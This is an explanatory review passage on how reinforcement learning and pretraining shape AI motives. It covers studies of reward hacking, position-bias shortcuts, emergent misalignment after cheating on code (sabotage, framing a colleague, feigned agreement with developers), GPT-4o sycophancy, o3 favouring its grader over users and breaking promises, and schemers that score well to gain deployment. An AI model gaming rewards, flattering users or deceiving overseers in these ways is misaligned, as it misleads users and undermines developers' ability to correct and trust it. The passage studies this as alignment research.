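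Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a harsher test with reinforcement learning. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models, with half a billion to 14 billion weights each, on 1,266 of these questions. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training, while its position varied in the other. Every rewarded answer was correct, but in the first version a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by always picking A.

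On 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions, many of the models trained on the A-only version kept choosing A. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 fell from 82% accuracy to 31%, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights scored about 67% after training on varied positions and about 26% after the A-only training, when it chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept high accuracy under the same rewards. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model was bigger than the 7-billion-weight Qwen.

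The models hadn't simply forgotten their mathematics. Mishra and colleagues had another language model judge how often the written reasoning supported the correct answer while the model selected a wrong one, usually A:

| Model | Varied positions | Always A | After further training on varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6% | 66% | under 1% |
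| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3% | 5% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A simpler check, which looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found fewer cases (19% for the 3-billion-weight Qwen), so the exact rates depend on the method. In one example, the model selects A after explicitly rejecting it in its reasoning, an especially clear case of a model that represents the intended answer and doesn't act on it.

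The shortcut also spread to general-knowledge and science questions. On 50 of these, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen's average rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. Mishra and colleagues then offered it a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and in none when it was option B. The model had therefore learned to pick A rather than to prefer harm, and this tendency seems better described as a habit than a drive.

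After the A-only training, the researchers trained the models for 200 more steps with the answers in varied positions. Some recovered almost fully, but others improved only on mathematics. In two of its three training runs, the small Qwen still chose A on about 84% of the general questions. A developer who checked only mathematics would have missed much of the remaining preference for A.

Mishra and colleagues describe solving the problems and always picking A as earning identical rewards, which is true only for a model that never makes mistakes. A model that solves 82% of the problems would also earn the reward on the other 18% by always picking A. The shortcut's advantage was probably larger early in training, because in the first two stages the models had to answer before writing out any reasoning. Weaker models would have gained most from the shortcut, which may partly explain why the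 larger Qwen models resisted it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a proxy that scores slightly higher than the target than about one that ties with it.

It is also an extreme case, since real training data rarely line up so perfectly with a single irrelevant feature. But the models had the intended ability beforehand, the reward was never wrong, and several models still followed something else. Anyone who is optimistic because the target is already available must also argue that it is the easiest way to a high score, or at least not much harder than the alternatives.

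Pretraining data also affects how far misaligned behaviour spreads beyond the setting where it was trained. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with artificial tasks that each had an intended version and a misaligned one. It varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from about a third to all of them, then trained the model on the misaligned version of one task in one setting. For an easy task, the pretraining mix made little difference. For a hard one, the spread to other settings, relative to the change in the trained setting, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the misaligned share increased. Pretraining that already includes the unwanted behaviour can therefore make it spread further, at least when the behaviour is hard to learn from scratch.

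### Safe behaviour from unfamiliar motives

So far both sides have assumed that safety depends on an AI having the right motives, or something very close to them. Yudkowsky and Soares think partial success would be of little use. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, they argue that a few humanlike drives would not be enough to produce a good outcome for people. An AI with its own strange form of curiosity might preserve humanity but alter it to its liking, much as people who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

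Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, accepts a good deal of this. He finds it quite plausible that AI motives will be strange. He also grants that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would leave a world people found nearly worthless. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI. In his view, they need systems that follow instructions safely and, above all, turn down chances to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power.

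In his view, the motives that matter here concern actions more than outcomes. Someone with a rule against lying asks whether a statement would be a lie, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. They may refuse to lie now even if doing so leads them to lie five times later. An AI could treat instructions similarly, checking whether each action follows them. It could still work towards a distant goal when asked, without wanting that goal for its own sake.

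To illustrate how much error this allows, Carlsmith describes an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. By the definitions used here, schmonesty is a proxy. It needn't be dangerous, as long as the two concepts agree in the situations the AI will actually meet. Two honest people may disagree about whether a bizarre hypothetical counts as lying and still agree about nearly everything in daily life. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, but they can still identify cats in unfamiliar photographs well enough to be useful.

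He suspects that rules for rejecting actions tolerate small errors better than goals do. Recognising cats in new photographs takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible, because a search for the extreme case will find any flaw in the concept. Rejecting dishonest actions is more like recognising cats. Even if an AI did search for the action that best fit a slightly wrong concept of honesty, that action would probably not involve taking over the world, whereas power is useful for almost any long-term goal.

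"Always choose A" was also a kind of schmonesty. It agreed with "choose the correct answer" on every training question, but on only about a quarter of the questions after the answers were shuffled. This doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument, because he never claims that agreement in training is enough. He wants developers to study in detail how behaviour carries over to new situations while the AI has no real opportunity to do harm. Shuffling the answers was a test of this kind, and it immediately exposed the habit of choosing A. Carlsmith similarly remarks that anyone testing ancestral humans could have found out quite easily that they didn't value reproductive success for its own sake. Developers can run such tests on an AI, but natural selection involved no such testing.

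Carlsmith lists many of the ways this could go wrong. An AI with a strong enough long-term goal may find a harmful plan that its rules don't forbid. The goal will override the rules if developers give them too little weight, but too much weight may make the AI too cautious to be useful. Strange motives also make behaviour harder to predict in situations nobody has tested. Worst of all, an AI that understood the tests could behave well in order to pass them, which neither ancestral humans nor image classifiers had reason to do.

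His hopes therefore rest mainly on AI systems of intermediate ability, with developers also limiting what those systems have the opportunity to do. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AI much more capable than people, and he wants the intermediate systems to help find a way to avoid that.

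## How reinforcement learning changes the dispositions of pretrained models

Developers can measure how often a model shows a behaviour before they start rewarding that behaviour, then track how the frequency changes during training. Nobody can do this for the ancestors of hummingbirds or humans. These measurements cover visible behaviour, but some recent experiments also test what drives it.

### Forecasts from frequency and advantage

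Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how reinforcement learning would change Beam, its large open-weight model. Other companies had reported that most safety-related behaviours are already in place before this stage. Reflection agreed that the starting model was a useful guide, but found that a behaviour's frequency could change dramatically during reinforcement learning. The starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the starting frequencies weren't those of the pretrained model.

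The method comes from population genetics and needs two measurements for each behaviour. One is its frequency, π. The other is its selective advantage, g, which is how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations among attempts at the same task. The behaviour's log-odds, L, then change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

κη is a constant for how fast the model learns under a given training recipe. Reflection fitted it on one completed run and reused it for the others, but measured π and g before training began, from a few dozen groups of scored attempts. A behaviour should become more common if its g is positive, become less common if its g is negative, and stay about as common as it was if its g is near zero.

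In Barzdukas and colleagues' analysis of ordinary gradient ascent, the factor π(1 − π) slows the growth of rare behaviours. If the advantage is fixed, a behaviour that starts at 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts at 10%. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long as the one that starts at 1%, whereas under the plain replicator equation it would take only one and a half times as long. Common behaviours gain most, which *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer dynamics".

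The main test used a related equation for the reward itself. It predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores among attempts at the same task, so progress stops once every attempt scores the same. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in the separate components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, accounting for about 62% of the variation. A simpler predictor, based only on how well the starting model could do if given several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46 and accounted for about 21%.

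Reflection makes a more modest claim about particular misbehaviours, which is that the equation predicted whether each would grow or shrink under a given reward function. The company used such predictions to discourage formulaic answers and needless formatting. These are habits of style, and predicting them correctly is not the same as predicting a model's goals.

An advantage measured at the start can also disappear later. Human raters who compared early versions of Beam cared most about whether an answer covered everything in the request. As the answers improved, coverage mattered less and staying focused mattered more, so a tendency to add material could lose its early advantage.

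### A missing behaviour and one that spread too far

Beam rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer, so rewards for admitting it would have had little to strengthen. Reflection first fine-tuned the model on examples, about two thirds of them admissions of ignorance and one third correct answers. It then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earns more on average than declining only when the model has more than an even chance of being right.

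Wrong answers became less common as training continued, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly stable. When Beam reasoned for longer about test questions it had declined after a little reasoning, it answered 41% of them wrongly before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards. The training changed when the model answered but didn't teach it new facts, so it was reweighting in the strict sense, and it moved the model towards what its developers intended. An earlier version of the reward had failed because it scored confident and hedged answers differently, and the model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording.

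Beam's developers could use examples to add a missing behaviour, but a developer first has to notice that it is missing. The same method could also introduce an unwanted behaviour if the examples contained one.

In some of Beam's training tasks, a simulated user gave only part of the necessary information, so the model had to ask for the rest. After training on these tasks, it also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added two graders to the reward for conversations. One penalised unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. The unnecessary questions then became less common.

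This behaviour meets two of the three conditions for a proxy drive. Training favoured asking because it helped with the tasks, and the tendency persisted where it didn't help. But the behaviour may not meet the third condition, that the model asked for the sake of asking. The model may instead have acquired a habit, or wrongly inferred that the user had more to tell it. Applying the informed-agent test, by telling the model that the user had nothing to add, could help show why it asked.

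Another result from Beam suggests that the starting frequencies don't fully describe a starting point. The developers rewrote the reasoning in their fine-tuning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. This didn't change the model's conversation scores before reinforcement learning, but under the same training recipe the scores then rose much faster than they had with the original examples.

### Which motives gain influence

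Two motives can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris apply the reasoning about selection directly to motives. They define a motivation as something in the model that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result. They use this definition to predict behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism. Their term is broader than "drive" and could even cover a tendency to close every bracket in code.

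On this account, a motive gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training rewards. Suppose a coding model earns reward partly by passing tests and partly by getting good ratings from another model. A desire to pass tests will gain influence, and a desire for the developers' praise may too, if the actions that earn praise also tend to earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris summarise this as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", which also describes how the taste for sweetness spread through evolution.

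But the proxy has to stay correlated with reward when the model pursues it. A model whose goal is a high number in the log files will gain influence if it gets the number by solving the task, but not if it edits the log files without affecting the reward used in training.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of model that could earn the highest possible reward. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, or something very close to it. A schemer wants some later outcome, such as a world full of paperclips, and scores well so that developers will deploy it and give it influence. The third kind has several narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, which together produce the best score.

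A model with a patchwork of motives is the most like a squirrel or a human. If it desires things for their own sake, and those desires matched what the developers wanted only during training, they are proxy drives. A reward-seeker's desire for reward is also a proxy drive, but a schemer pursues reward only as a means to its final goal, which could be almost anything.

When scheming, reward-seeking and a patchwork of narrow drives all earn the same reward, reward doesn't distinguish between them, and the outcome depends on the prior. Pretraining is one part of that prior, but Mallen and Shlegeris list others, and they don't all favour the same result. For example, far more possible goals would lead to scheming than to reward-seeking, which counts in favour of scheming. Narrow drives need less reasoning than a long-term plan, which counts in favour of the patchwork.

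If the reward is flawed, the motive that developers intend will usually not be among those that earn the most reward. For example, a model that aims only to write correct code will earn less than one that also satisfies faulty tests. The intended motive may still have considerable influence on the model's behaviour, because developers don't train models until they behave optimally. Mallen and Shlegeris say that many current models probably finish training without trying some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, which leaves their behaviour closer to that of the pretrained model. They expect pretraining to matter less as developers add more reinforcement learning.

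Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the order of events could matter in ways their model doesn't capture. If training penalises a crude form of cheating early on, the AI might never try a subtler form that would have gone undetected.

### Choosing among existing strategies

The effect of the starting point is clearest for skills. *Select and Improve* taught a small language model to solve arithmetic puzzles in which unfamiliar symbols stood for the numbers. Each puzzle gave a list of operations and either the starting number or the result, and the model had to find the other. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reason forwards through the operations, backwards from the result, or in either direction at random. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on longer puzzles of six to nine steps.

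| Strategies taught beforehand | Accuracy on longer puzzles before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model with both strategies learned which one suited each type of puzzle within about 40 training steps, then kept getting better at carrying them out. The forward-only model was already almost perfect at finding results, but its accuracy at finding starting numbers rose only from 10.7% to 11.0%. More training didn't lead it to invent the missing strategy. Reinforcement learning improved the backward-only model's existing strategy without replacing it, raising its accuracy on the puzzles that suited that strategy from 38.9% to 96.0%.

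Matching strategies to puzzles is like relinking, since it ties existing responses to new triggers. It also shows that performance can change greatly even when training adds no new strategy. However, the experiment is evidence about skills rather than motives.

### How long the effects of pretraining text last

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it later behaves as an AI assistant. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In two versions, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The researchers then gave the models two sets of dilemmas in which one choice was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those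 in only one of the sets.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same later training, but their starting points still mattered. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on extra text about good behaviour. Even the version trained on extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure makes unwanted behaviour easier for later training to target.

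The later training consisted of imitating good answers and learning from pairs of better and worse ones. It didn't include the long reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that companies now use. The dilemmas were also multiple-choice questions, which measure how a model predicts an AI assistant would act and don't show that the model has goals. Anthropic had reported a related effect on reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Training a model on documents about reward hacking made it do this more or less often, depending on what the documents described, and the change often lasted through later training.

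In March 2026 OpenAI tested the documents written by Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of the model: one trained on documents about well-behaved AI, one on documents about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. Each version then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On dilemmas like those in the earlier study, the versions still differed in the expected order, but by less than before.

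In seven other tests, mostly of conversations, the good and bad documents usually led to similar results, with two exceptions that went in opposite directions. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions didn't differ significantly on average. Alignment scores on most of the conversation tests rose during reinforcement learning, so more training isn't always harmful. OpenAI suggests that its 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. That could be right, though Tice and colleagues got a large effect from about 500 million tokens added near the end of pretraining.

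### When equally successful motives separate

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose which crew to send on a fictional trading voyage. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a set of rules called the Charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who chose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned every model on the task with 8,192 examples, deliberately using only cases in which both approaches led to the same choice.

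When the researchers later separated the two, the models mostly did what their earlier documents had described. The Charter-trained model followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. We would expect this if the prior determines which disposition a model adopts when several do equally well.

However, changing only 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit broke the tie and reduced the Charter-trained model's adherence from 90% to 13%. The corresponding change to favour the Charter reduced the profit-trained model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the Charter-trained models with and without the change endorsed the Charter about equally, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

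The prior also had less effect when reinforcement learning replaced imitation. In another model, Charter documents increased Charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous task, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect at first, which shrank slightly over 256 training steps. The model sometimes considered and even quoted the Charter's rules, then chose the cheapest crew. Finding the lowest price may be easier than checking several rules.

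The 2% result counts against relying on the prior, because real rewards probably favour the wrong thing in at least a few percent of cases. These results don't establish a drive, though, since a model that chooses the cheapest crew might have a drive for profit or might only have learned a rule for choosing crews. The Charter-trained models did become more sensitive to price after the conflicting examples, which suggests a trade-off between cost and rules rather than a single fixed response.

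### Training against a model's character

A stronger test of the starting point is to reward a model for breaking its own rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open-weight model from OpenAI to follow a written constitution, which included rules against causing harm and cheating on evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that came in a particular form. Halfway through this second stage, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests in a test, compared with 82% for the original model given the same rewards. By the end, the rates were about equal.

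Rewarding the model for following its constitution on some other prompts at the same time slowed the change further, but the rate of harmful responses still reached 65%. A model whose constitution contained no rule against harm took about as long to change as the others. So the delay doesn't seem to have come from caring about harm in particular, which makes it weaker evidence that a good motive slowed the change.

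The character-trained models learned to cheat on coding tasks too. Some effects of the character training survived, including a lower rate of cheating on written tasks unlike the coding tasks in training. Where harmful behaviour did spread, the character-trained models argued in 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. This may be a remaining trace of the constitution, but it didn't stop the behaviour that earned the reward. Khursheed and colleagues show a rewarded behaviour becoming common, and perhaps a habit of making excuses for it, but they don't show a desire to do harm for its own sake.

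### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model in public use. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and sometimes encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its account that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new reward had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from its usual tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch specifically measured sycophancy.

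This looks like a change in selective advantage. The model had already learned to flatter in pretraining, and the new rewards favored flattery more than the old ones had. The episode doesn't show whether the model wanted approval, had a habit of praising people, or treated praise as a way of helping them. It also doesn't show what longer training would have done, since OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

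Researchers have since tested remedies in small models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* used a medical conversation task that partly rewarded sycophancy and a coding task that allowed cheating. It compared penalties for detected cheating with changes to the training prompts. Models trained with the best methods performed as well as models trained where cheating wasn't possible.

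Better graders also help, but only partly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, models trained with weak graders on medical and scientific questions earned much higher scores from those graders, but not correspondingly higher scores from better ones. The gap grew with training. Stronger graders made it much smaller but didn't remove it, and they couldn't penalise failures that the scoring rules left out. Similarly, in one of Beam's early training runs, conversation quality peaked and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its reward model.

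### From cheating on code to wider misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying effect. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or in documents it learned from beforehand, then trained it on real tasks that rewarded the cheating. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), learning to cheat led to misconduct on unrelated tests, including sabotage, cooperating with malicious people, and pretending to share the developers' aims. The documents alone had not had this effect.

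Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using human feedback to train good behaviour in a wider range of situations, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions permit the behaviour that the reward favours, so the model need not see itself as disobedient when it cheats. The reworded requests for insecure code had a similar effect.

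Pretraining may have linked cheating to other kinds of bad conduct, so that training a model to cheat makes it more like a character who would do all of them. The inoculation result fits this idea better, and is hard to explain if the cheating alone causes the wider misconduct. If so, the wider misconduct is closer to a by-product, like Alice's refusals, than to a proxy drive, because the coding rewards never favoured it for its own effects. The cheating is a better candidate for a proxy, but a model can also cheat out of habit or because it misunderstands the task.

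Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their models regularly learned to cheat, but didn't consistently misbehave in other ways. In the runs that taught the cheats through documents, two Olmo models learned to use them and two models from OpenAI didn't. After training, the Olmo models' misconduct across the tests averaged about 6% to 13%. Most of the increase came from one test, which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. In one run, the model did this 65% of the time. The documents alone also increased misconduct in two of the models, which didn't happen in Anthropic's study.

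Yudelson and Ivanov left out the introductory documents, so two larger open-weight models had to discover the cheats through reinforcement learning alone. The models cheated often and sometimes cheated on new tasks too, but tests found essentially no wider misconduct. Strong warnings against cheating, added partway through one run, reduced it only briefly. The models then cheated despite the warnings, but their behavior did not otherwise get worse.

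Yudelson and Ivanov infer that their models had learned a collection of tricks and perhaps a slight drive to use them. A model with a general desire for reward should have searched for ways to cheat wherever it could raise its score, but these models often gave up after one idea, even when a little more searching would have worked. Most of what they learned is therefore better described as strengthened habits. The researchers caution that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more general, and the models already showed a small tendency to try new tricks.

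These studies differ in their models, their tasks and what the models knew about cheating beforehand, so they don't show which difference matters most. They suggest that whether cheating leads to wider misconduct depends on the starting model as well as the reward, so a developer can't assume that another model will or won't respond like Anthropic's.

### Whether a model pursues the score

To identify a model's motive, researchers need to change what it believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, with opposite claims for each copy. One copy learned that the grader preferred one coding style while the user or developer preferred another, and the other copy learned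 the reverse. If both copies then favoured the style they associated with the grader, the researchers could rule out a simple preference for one style as the explanation.

Researchers tested models from several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The models often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, and this tendency generally grew as training continued. When the grader wasn't involved, their preferences between other authorities changed much less. The growth therefore seems to have been specific to whatever produced the score.

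The effect extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Late in training, its honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, though this belief had made little difference early on. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, the model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

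A fixed habit wouldn't reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader reversed, so Højmark and colleagues provide much better evidence of a motive than a count of flattering or dishonest answers could. The method also works on models with deliberately changed tendencies. After researchers trained one open-weight model to cheat for reward, its preference for the grader's side rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on a measure of coding style.

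*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that training on an exploitable reward strengthens a model's internal representation of the proxy before the model visibly cheats, and suggests measuring this as an early warning. However, a model can represent the proxy without having it as a goal.

The o3 result meets most of the definition of a proxy drive. In training, satisfying the grader presumably often coincided with doing what the developers wanted, and the model continued to satisfy the grader when the two differed. It is unclear whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might instead seek approval to avoid modification or gain influence later, which would make approval only an instrumental goal.

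Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that could help, in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour but make clear that they will try to remove the tendency if the model accepts. A model that wants reward for its own sake should accept, while one that wants lasting influence should refuse, because accepting would reveal what the developers want to remove. But a refusal would be hard to interpret, since a model with the intended motives would also refuse.
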